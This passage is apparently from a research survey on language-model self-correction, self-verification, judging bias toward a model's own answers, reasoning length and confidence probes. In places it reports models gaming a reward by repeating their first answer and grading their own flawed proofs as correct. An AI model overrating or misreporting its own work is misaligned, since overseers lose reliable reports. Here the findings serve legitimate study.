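Training it on examples of successful corrections did little good. The model mainly learned to leave its answers alone, and in one version no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result, because a model can earn the full reward by giving its best answer immediately and then repeating it. Their method, SCoRe, begins by training only the second attempt, while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. It then trains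 both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. The bonus is α for correcting a wrong answer, −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and zero for repeating the first answer. After this training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second.

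Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The reported counts imply that k, the share of right answers kept, rose from 0.70 to 0.98, while f, the share of wrong answers fixed, rose only from 0.10 to 0.15. With the old f, the trained model would still have finished at about 62%, but with the old k it would have dropped to about 48%. SCoRe also did better than majority voting alone with the same amount of computation. A majority vote over 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of those 32 for revisions raised it by 10.5.

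A model can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning, and a proof has no final number to check against an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier model to judge whole proofs. Experts scored proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor gaps and 0 if they had fatal errors, and the researchers rewarded the verifier for matching those scores. The verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while reporting flaws that did not exist. To prevent this, the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the reported flaws were real.

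The model that wrote the proofs tended to call its own work correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So the researchers made it grade every proof it wrote, and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-grading score

The self-grading score is high when the model's grade matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier accepts the analysis. A worthless proof can therefore earn 0.24 if the model grades it as worthless, but it earns nothing if the model gives it full marks.

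After this training, the model's proofs improved over as many as seven revisions, and the proofs it graded highest were better than its average. However, the verifier graded the proofs in that experiment, and the model had learned to agree with the verifier, so both may miss some of the same errors. Human experts marked the model's answers to competition problems. With extensive checking of many candidate proofs, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

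Other groups have also trained models to solve problems and check solutions together, partly because models that learn from automatically checkable answers are often overconfident in their output, according to *FABSVer* (2026). *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models only to judge their own solutions. These models solved maths problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and sometimes better, with shorter reasoning. Judging a solution seems to use much of the same mathematical ability as writing one.

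### When checking is easier than answering

Some newer models gain from intrinsic revision on some kinds of task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several benchmarks, including SAT puzzles, in which the model must find true-or-false settings that make a long logical formula true. Finding such settings can take a lot of searching, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Four of the models improved substantially on these puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100%.

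The table shows k and f for some of these experiments and for SCoRe, calculated from the published counts.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | k | f | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, competition maths, untrained | 52.6% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 41.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, competition maths, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 0.98 | 0.15 | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT puzzles | 75.6% | 1.00 | 0.74 | 93.6% |
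| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 0.62 | 0.20 | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 0.37 | 0.17 | 20.0% |

When revising its answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its right answers to wrong ones on the SAT puzzles, but it did so for more than a third of its right answers on the reasoning questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, DeepSeek V3.1 changed nearly two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy still rose because it had so many wrong answers to correct. This gain is weak evidence that the model checked its answers, since a model that ignored its first answer and solved each question again more carefully could produce the same figures. Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with a vote over an equal number of responses.

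In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its answers excessively when playing Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. It replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

A count of successful corrections can hide this kind of damage. Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) report in *Think²* that prompts based on planning, monitoring and evaluation tripled successful self-corrections in models with about 8 billion parameters. This raises f, but the effect on accuracy also depends on k. Comparisons of f between models can also rest on very few errors. Li (2026) found in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors on maths problems, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected only 16.7%. Li suggests that stronger models make rarer but deeper errors. However, the DeepSeek model got 94% of 500 problems right,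 so it made only about 30 errors and fixed about five.

Checking an answer can be harder than producing one. If a question has only one right answer, anyone who can produce it can check a candidate by comparing the two, so checking should be no harder than answering. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that this reasoning fails when there are many right answers. Its example is drawing two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) with different structures, which is easy to do, for instance by giving one an extra line. Deciding whether someone else's two graphs differ in structure can take much more work, because the same structure can be drawn in many ways.

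For facts, the difference between generating an answer and verifying one resembles that between recall and recognition in people. Answering "What is the capital of Australia?" takes recall, while "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" takes only recognition. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that they were reliably better at verifying than at generating, but only within a certain range of exposure to a fact in training. Rereading an answer should therefore help most with half-learned facts, since a model that never learned Australia's capital has no knowledge to check "Sydney" against.

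In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the individual steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had solved correctly. A model that approved every step would get the same score on both measures, so the models were not simply approving everything. But where fewer than half the steps were right, a model could also score higher at judging than at solving by rejecting every step.

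### Preference for one's own answers

Developers often use a model to choose between two answers, one of which may be its own. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models could recognise their own outputs and favoured them, and that better recognition was associated with a stronger preference.

It is reasonable for a judge to prefer its own answer when that answer is better, so later studies counted only cases in which it was worse. This can still mislead, because a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, and if it chooses at random it will pick its own wrong answer half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They then measured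 how much more often the judge chose its own wrong answer than the replacement.

On MMLU questions it had got wrong, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own answer 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than it favoured another model's wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own answer 62% of the time, a difference of 19 points. Over 37,448 comparisons, controlling for how often models favoured another model's wrong answer accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The bias is real for some models and tasks, but most of what earlier studies measured was probably uncertainty.

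The remaining self-preference may arise because judges give higher scores to text they find more predictable, which includes their own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs within the range most predictable to the judges. On a ratio where 1 means no bias, the preference was still clear on coding tasks, at 1.48, but almost disappeared on health questions, at 1.03. Judges also favoured their own outputs more when they recognised them. A model could recognise its own output from the style of the text alone, without any memory of writing it.

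### Errors that models miss in their own text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical mistakes in two places. In one example, the mistake is that 1 + 1 equals 3. When it appeared in the user's message, the model explained that the answer was 2. When it appeared in the model's own reply, the model simply ended its turn. Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own error)/(accuracy after user's error)

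If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages but only 20% of those in its own replies, its blind spot is 75%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

Adding the single word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the gap by 89.3%, so the models evidently had the knowledge to correct themselves but lacked a cue to use it. Tsui attributes this to post-training, where example responses for ordinary assistants rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models, many of which contain such corrections, reduced the gap by 76%. Models that already check and backtrack in their reasoning traces showed little or no gap.

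Tsui inserted the errors, so the 64.5% figure does not measure how often models overlook mistakes in normal use. When models were shown their own real mistakes in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The two conditions also differ in more than apparent authorship, because a model has to start a new reply after a user's message but can just stop after its own answer. The experiment therefore tests whether a model corrects itself unprompted, and is weaker evidence of how well it judges its work when asked.

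In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for software bugs and rate how likely each patch was to be correct, then checked the patches with software tests. When a patch appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message, the ratings separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC dropped to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply. The ratings of bad patches rose most.

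Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself. The bias was also weaker when another model or a person had written the code. This may be because whatever led the model to a faulty solution, such as misreading the bug report, still influences its rating. Starting a new conversation removes some of that influence, so it is a good way for a developer to have a model review its own code.

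This result is also relevant to whether checking requires privileged access. A model that rates its patch in the original conversation can still draw on the activations from writing it, while in a new conversation it has only the text. Those activations could have improved the ratings if they held useful information about where the model had been unsure, but the ratings were worse in the original conversation. The information may still exist but be outweighed by the bias. Researchers could look for it by comparing the model's ratings with those of an equally capable model that reads the same conversation.

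The successes in revision show that a model can improve its output by reading it as text, without access to the process that produced it. Substituting values into a SAT formula works the same way whoever proposed them, and DeepSeek's verifier judges a proof from the problem and the written argument.

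## Studies of how reasoning models adjust their thinking

Reasoning models do much of their checking while writing the reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 was working out how many ways eight people can sit round a table if three of them want to sit together. It first got the correct answer, 720. Then it tried fixing the seat of one of the three and got 240, went back and forth between the two methods, and by the twentieth round of reconsideration had a third answer, 480.

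In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović and colleagues (2025) divided 400 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces into stages. The model usually restates the problem, then makes a long first attempt that leads to an answer. It then goes through rounds of reconsideration before committing to a final answer. In the longer rounds, it usually tries a new method. In the short ones, it either drops a new method before finishing it or rechecks something it has already checked, which they call *rumination*.

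### How training produces long traces

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes several traces for the same problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the text of successful traces more likely and the text of failed ones less likely. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the seating problem and gets 4 right. If 3 of those 4 contain a passage that begins with "wait" and catches a mistake, and only 2 of the 12 failures do, such passages will tend to become more common, without anyone having to write or label examples of good checks. Planning, backtracking and changes of method can spread in the same way if they tend to accompany right answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning, wrote increasingly long traces as training continued.

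The reward applies to the whole trace, so training also reinforces any useless checks in a successful trace. If the reward ignores length, nothing discourages these redundant checks. One would therefore expect this kind of training to produce some excess checking, even in a model that could tell when it had done enough.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes occasionally, so these habits must begin in earlier training. For DeepSeek-R1, that training included synthetic examples. Marjanović and colleagues think the developers probably filtered these examples and corrected some of them to show particular reasoning patterns. One participant in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, had the impression that early reasoning training mostly turned the base model's existing skills up or down so that it used them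 at better moments.

That is an impression rather than a measurement, but experiments on ordinary assistants are consistent with it. In Tsui's experiments, models without reasoning training corrected far more of their own errors when "Wait" followed the mistake. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, got similar models to explore alternatives and backtrack by showing them example traces. Both studies used models that had already gone through post-training, so the results show that assistants have unused skill, but not how much of it the base models had.

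### A rule for when to stop

Ideally, a model would keep reasoning for as long as the expected gain in accuracy is worth more than the extra computation. Let p be the chance that its current answer is right, p′ the chance after another stretch of reasoning, V the value of a right answer and c the cost of the stretch. The model should continue while

V × (p′ − p) > c

Suppose a right answer is worth 100 cents and 1,000 tokens of reasoning cost 2 cents. Another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 2 percentage points. The table shows made-up chances of a right answer for two problems.

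| Tokens of reasoning | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 35% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 96% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 96% | 66% |
| 6,000 | 96% | 69% |
| 7,000 | 96% | 70% |

The model should stop after 1,000 tokens on the easy problem and after 6,000 on the hard one. If a problem is so hard that the chance of a correct answer stays near zero however long the model reasons, it should stop immediately. Looking only one step ahead can make the model stop too early. Suppose the next 3,000 tokens don't improve the chance of a correct answer, but the 1,000 after that raise it by 40 points. The model should continue, because all 4,000 tokens cost 8 cents and the gain is worth 40 cents.

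Checking an answer, like revising a finished one, is more useful when the answer is likely to be wrong, so most checks should go to doubtful answers.

A model can't look up these chances, so following the rule requires monitoring as well as control. Liu and colleagues describe one attempt to train models to estimate the value of further reasoning before they start it. They also report that language models are generally poor at dividing limited effort between problems and at deciding whether to persist or move on.

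### Length and difficulty

Reasoning models write more on harder problems, but they often write much more than they need to on easy ones. In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B when prompted to skip its reasoning, when reasoning as usual, and with a method that stops the reasoning once the model judges it sufficient. The table shows accuracy and the average number of tokens per response.

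| Test | Reasoning skipped | Reasoning left alone | Reasoning stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 95.1%, 278 | 96.2%, 1,672 | 96.2%, 849 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 88.2%, 852 | 95.4%, 4,503 | 95.0%, 2,247 |
| Harder competition maths (AMC) | 77.5%, 2,065 | 97.5%, 6,562 | 97.5%, 3,975 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 55.6%, 1,286 | 65.7%, 7,513 | 66.2%, 5,916 |
| Olympiad problems | 51.7%, 2,029 | 67.0%, 8,555 | 68.9%, 5,755 |

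Without intervention, the model wrote five times as much for an olympiad problem as for a school problem. Reasoning added 2.3 percentage points of accuracy per 1,000 tokens on the olympiad problems, but only 0.8 on school maths (1.1 points for about 1,400 extra tokens), which would not be worth paying for at the prices in the example above. These are averages, and the last thousand tokens probably added less than the first. Stopping early saved half the tokens on the two easiest tests, with almost no change in accuracy, but only about a fifth on the science questions.

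Other studies have also found that reasoning models think for longer than they need to. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) reports that models used 5 to 20 times more computation on simple tasks, mainly because they verified too much and explored too many alternatives, and were no more accurate. Marjanović and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 calculating the total number of bolts in a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and "half that much" white. It reached the right answer of three, then rechecked several times what "half that much" referred to.

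A model's reasoning can also get longer for the wrong reason. In another of their tests, DeepSeek-R1 was given a passage with each factual question. It wrote about 200 tokens on average when the passage was relevant and correct, but about 1,300 when the passage was irrelevant, even though it ended 94% of those answers by saying that it did not know.

A harder problem doesn't always need more reasoning. *Critical Thinking* (2025) tested models on tasks built from simple abstract machines, which move from one state to another as they read a string of symbols. The best length for a reasoning trace depended strongly on how many steps the machine took and much less on how many states it had, probably because a trace mainly helps the model keep track of the machine's current state. If so, a long chain of easy steps can need a longer trace than a short problem that is hard to understand.

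### Hard problems

Long traces are more often wrong than short ones, even on the same problem. Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 DeepSeek-R1 traces for each of 30 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. On many problems, accuracy rose with trace length up to a point and then fell. Multiplication showed a similar pattern, but only for numbers of 7 to 11 digits. The model always succeeded with smaller numbers and almost always failed with numbers of more than 12 digits, regardless of how long it reasoned.

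They conclude that each problem has a "sweet spot", beyond which more reasoning leads to worse performance. But a trace may be long because the model has already gone wrong. They offer two explanations, and only in the second does the extra reasoning cause the error. In the first, the model starts down a wrong path and keeps trying until it gives up, so stopping earlier would not have helped. In the second, it finds the right answer and then wrongly rejects it. If this were common, stopping models early should raise their accuracy noticeably. In the experiments by Xiang and colleagues, average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.4 points across three sizes of Qwen3. Harm from cutting off useful reasoning could have cancelled some of the benefit, but the simplest reading is that most excess reasoning wastes computation without making the answer wrong.

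The opposite fault, *underthinking*, is abandoning a promising method too early. DeepSeek-R1's traces contain many short rounds in which it starts a new method and then drops it. In the seating problem, it began a formula with "maybe", wrote "perhaps not", and moved on. Such passages do not show that persisting would have helped, since some methods should be dropped. A researcher could test this by making the model continue from the point where it switched and measuring how often it then reached the right answer.

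### Whether reflection changes the answer

A passage that begins with "wait" may correct a mistake, or it may only add text without changing the model's answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often each happens. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five maths tests, and used another language model to find every line that contained a candidate answer. They treated the text between consecutive candidates as a reflection and checked whether the answer had changed.

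More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. Models also reflected more on the easier tests than on the harder ones, though under the rule above they would do the reverse.

Even if fewer than 2% of a model's reflections correct an error, the model may correct a much larger share of its errors. Suppose it writes 100 traces, reflects five times in each, and starts with a wrong answer in 20 of them. If it corrects 4 of those 20, it has fixed a fifth of its mistakes, but only 4 of its 500 reflections, or 0.8%, are corrective. The effect on accuracy is a better measure of how much reflection helps. Text after the first candidate answer took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These figures leave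 out the effect of any backtracking before the first answer, which could matter more.

*DyCon* (2026) suggests an even larger excess. It used a language model to find the earliest step at which the correct answer appeared. The median was 33% of the way through the trace for QwQ-32B and 43% for a small Qwen3 model. However, this method relies on already knowing the correct answer. When that answer first appears, it may be only one of several guesses, and the reasoning model may need some of the remaining steps to tell which is right.

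Reflections may be more useful as training material than when a model is answering a question. Kang and colleagues took traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut them off after each of its first six appearances. They trained two ordinary models on each version, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on the longest traces were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Almost all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers rather than better self-correction. Kang and colleagues suggest that the repeated checks exposed the models to several ways of solving each mathematics problem.

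### Whether models track their progress

To stop at the right time, a model needs some information about how far it has got. Models do poorly when researchers ask them for this information in words. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 could not detect the length of its own traces. Marjanović and colleagues found it very difficult to make the model write a specified number of tokens. They also regard its rumination as evidence against real monitoring, because the model expresses confidence in a step and soon re-examines it.

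Activations give a more favourable picture. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, studied two distilled models, which are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They gave each token in a trace a number for its relative position, so that the 300th token of 1,000 got 0.3. Then they looked for a single direction θ in the activations h from which they could estimate that number:

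estimated progress = θ · h

The estimates followed the true position fairly well on new problems. A slightly more complex method that also used earlier tokens gave smooth estimates and still worked on a second maths test not used in training.

A good estimate of position from the activations does not show that the model uses this information. Traces tend to open by restating the problem and close with a summary, so the activations could reveal position by encoding what kind of passage the model is writing. Eisenstadt and colleagues therefore also added a multiple of θ to the activations at each step, which makes the model appear further along. Without the shift, the larger distilled model had not finished the seating problem after 2,048 tokens. With it, the model stopped after 806 tokens and gave the right answer, 720.

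This shows that the direction affects when the model stops, but not quite that the model uses an estimate of its own progress. Eisenstadt and colleagues made the change in the last layer, just before the network chooses a token, so the shift may simply favour the words that people and models write when they are finishing. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) also steered activations towards or away from a direction associated with stopping. Small shifts shortened or lengthened the reasoning and changed accuracy by about 1%, while large ones made the model repeat the same steps in a loop.

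Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1, which failed to report its trace length, may differ fundamentally from the distilled models, whose activations encode their position in the trace. The tests differed too much to support that, because one asked a model for a report and the other read its activations directly. A model may well encode its position without being able to report it. Later work has used similar methods to try to read a model's chance of being right from its activations, but this is different from its position in a trace.

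### Reasoning and confidence

Reflection can change a model's confidence in its answer without changing the answer. Yoon and colleagues stopped a distilled DeepSeek model at many points in a reasoning trace and asked for its answer and its confidence. The model correctly answered "Cleisthenes" every time. Its confidence rose when it wrote that Cleisthenes had created a council of 500, fell when it brought up Pericles as a possible answer, and rose again when it rejected Pericles. Kang and colleagues would count all of this as confirmation, but this kind of reflection could improve a confidence estimate.

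Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models usually estimate their confidence better than ordinary models do. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts built from the same base models, on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure, including calibration error and AUROC. More accurate answers cannot explain all of this improvement, because on one set of factual questions the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its counterpart but had a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

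Calibration often improved more than sensitivity. On trivia questions, the ordinary model Qwen2.5 gave more than 80% of its answers a confidence of about 85% or 95%. A reasoning model based on it spread its ratings more widely, which cut the calibration error from 0.129 to 0.042 but raised AUROC only from 0.769 to 0.782.

The reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate as their reasoning traces went on, and removing the passages of exploration and backtracking made it significantly less accurate. Telling a model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little. The benefit seems to come from gathering more evidence about the question rather than from introspection.

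Qwen3 should provide the cleanest comparison, because the same model can answer with or without extended reasoning. However, the published figures for Qwen3 with reasoning are identical to those for QwQ, a different model, so one set is probably a copying error. The ordinary model had the higher AUROC in three of the 36 comparisons. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format, since the ordinary models lowered their confidence when the answer they had worked out was not among the options. They call this an unearned advantage. Not finding the answer among the options is a good reason for doubt, but a model can use it only when options are given.

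*A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* (Sha, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on 17 models. Larger models reasoned better but were not reliably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In some series, the smallest models were the best at this. Sha and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' long and deterministic traces, which improved performance but made self-evaluation less accurate. Small models trained on those traces also became worse at self-evaluation.

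According to *The Cognition/Metacognition Trade-Off*, a paper about people published in *Psychological Science*, the fastest way to reach a given accuracy is to gather evidence until it crosses a fixed threshold and then decide. This makes confidence less informative, because every decision rests on about the same amount of evidence. Someone who always stops at 90% sure will also be 90% sure of their mistakes. The confidence of a language model that reasons until its answer looks settled could become less informative in the same way, so stopping efficiently may partly conflict with giving informative confidence. Nobody has yet shown that this happens in language models.

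Liu and colleagues point out that Sha and colleagues used only tasks that involve manipulating digits. If a model miscopies a digit in such a task and then follows the procedure correctly, its trace may contain nothing that would lower its confidence in the result. Reasoning about a factual question gives it more chances to come across conflicting evidence. Sha and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, while Yoon and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning training. Yoon and colleagues used a broader range of tasks, so their results are probably a better guide to ordinary questions, but the matter is not settled. Xiang and colleagues cite other work in which reasoning models were overconfident, especially when wrong, and became more so the longer they reasoned.

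### Control from outside the model

When a reasoning model stops by itself, it produces a marker that closes the trace. Without intervention, Qwen3-14B, for example, wrote longer traces for harder tests but reasoned too much on the easiest. Eisenstadt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers increasingly design models to adapt their thinking to the task. But when a product adapts its thinking, the cause may be something other than the model's own judgement.

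Many commercial models have an effort setting that lets a user or developer request more or less reasoning. A router makes a similar choice automatically, sending each request to a faster or a more thorough model. Qwen3 has a setting that turns off extended reasoning by placing an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply. In all these cases, something other than the answering model assesses how much reasoning the question needs.

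Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to follow length instructions in the prompt, rewarding it both for correct answers and for keeping to the stated length. The model can control the length of its own reasoning, which DeepSeek-R1 could not do reliably, but the user still decides how much reasoning the problem needs.

A program can also cut the reasoning off. The simplest method sets a fixed token budget, inserts the marker that ends the reasoning when the model reaches it, and prompts the model for an answer. Marjanović and colleagues found that this could cut DeepSeek-R1's output on school maths by nearly half without much loss of accuracy. Kang and colleagues stopped the reasoning once a few plausible answers had appeared, which reduced token use by 24.5% but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points.

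Xiang and colleagues' method makes more use of the model's own judgement. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often comes just after it has found an answer, a program shows it the question and the trace so far. The program then asks it to rate from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient. If the score is high enough, the program adds the closing marker. Otherwise the model continues, and the program waits at least 64 tokens before asking again. The method shortened responses by 28.9% to 34.9% on average, depending on model size, and by more than half on programming tasks.

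Here the model does the monitoring and the program does the control. The monitoring is rather coarse, since Xiang and colleagues required a score of 100 and accuracy fell significantly when they set the threshold low. The model also reads its trace as an outside reviewer would, so its success isn't evidence of privileged access. *The Evolution of Thought* describes a program that tracks how highly the model ranks the closing marker among possible next tokens, without asking the model for a judgement. This cut token use by up to 44% without loss of accuracy, which suggests that a model's probabilities often indicate that it could stop earlier than it does.

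Using fewer tokens doesn't always save time. An earlier method, DEER, makes the model produce trial answers during its reasoning and stops when one has high enough confidence. When Xiang and colleagues timed it on AMC problems, it used about 30% fewer tokens than uninterrupted reasoning but took 15.6 seconds instead of 8.3. Their own method took 6.2 seconds.

Adding the closing marker does not guarantee that the reasoning ends. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that some models continued reasoning inside the answer and later produced a second closing marker. With DEER, this happened in 34% of QwQ-32B's responses and 16% of those from a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, but in under 3% of those from two other models. On MATH-500, it never happened with the distilled model when the model had stopped reasoning by itself. It became more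 common as the program cut off more of the reasoning, reaching about 40% when more than 90% was missing.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models were giving too little weight to the inserted marker. When they increased later tokens' attention to it, most of the extra reasoning disappeared. Accuracy over all 500 problems hardly changed. But on the 99 problems where the distilled model had kept reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, so the extra reasoning had probably helped in some of those cases.

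## Internal signals that carry confidence

When a reasoning model keeps rechecking an answer that is already right, its activations may contain a good signal that it could stop. Researchers look for such signals with *probes*, which read a property from the activations, and *interventions*, which alter the activations to see how the output changes.

At every token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. To build a probe, a researcher records such a list for each of many questions, marks the model's answers as right or wrong, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind uses the difference between two averages:

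w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − m) · w / |w|

Here μ_right and μ_wrong are the average activations for questions the model got right and wrong, m is the midpoint between them, and h is the activations for a new question. Suppose each set of activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1). A new question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, which puts it on the "right" side. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups.

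A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information that predicts whether its answers are correct, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. Activations encode many properties of a text, including its length and topic. If a model gets most long questions wrong, a probe that detects only length will predict its errors.

To find out whether the model itself uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal while keeping the prompt the same. They can add a multiple of the direction w to the activations (*steering*) or replace the activations with ones recorded on another run (*patching*). If steering along w makes the model answer questions it would otherwise decline, later parts of the network must respond to that direction. A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a network, so researchers usually compare the result with the effect of steering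 along a random direction or making the same change at a neighbouring token.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

The best-known example of such a signal comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. When they gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". Training on text prediction encourages guessing, so something must suppress the guess when Claude acts as an assistant.

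To find it, they built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used the copy to trace which features strengthen or suppress others on a particular prompt, then tested the resulting map by changing the same features in Claude itself.

On the Batkin question, features related to sport make Claude more likely to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features has a stronger effect, so Claude apologises instead. This group receives input from features that are active whenever the text is formatted as a conversation with an assistant, so refusal appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names further strengthen the refusal.

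If the question is about Michael Jordan, the name activates features for Jordan, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude says "Basketball". Claude therefore seems to answer when recognition of the name switches off the default refusal.

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed them during the Jordan question, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

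The mechanism can also fail. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to weaken the refusal, even though Claude could not correctly name one of his papers. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on the study's own team, Claude said it could not confidently name a paper.

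This account is incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude refuse the Jordan question, and altering its answers required changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes.

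Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had earlier found similar signals in open models, in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group but not the other, across all four types of entity. One feature responded to "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the made-up "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine".

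The researchers had found the features in the base version of the model, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that post-training connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model refuse almost every question. The change was about twice the size of the activations, so this result alone might show only that an extreme change can cause refusals. But refusals also became much rarer when the researchers altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write to the feature's direction, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on the signal.

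The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Certain parts of the network fetch facts about a name by attending to the name's last token, and strengthening the feature made them attend to it less. The feature has less effect on what the model says about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given film or song, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering shifted its answers only slightly.

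### Probes that predict right answers

Recognising a name is a crude guide to whether an answer will be right. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) tried to predict correctness more directly, using the difference between averages described above. They read the activations at the last token of the question, before the model wrote anything, in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained the probes only on trivia questions and tested them on other subjects.

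They compared the probes with the model's own stated confidence and with an outside predictor. The predictor was trained on the same record of right and wrong answers, but its only input was a numerical summary of the question's text. The table gives the AUROC of each method, averaged over the six models.

| Questions | Probe | Outside predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used in training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
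| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
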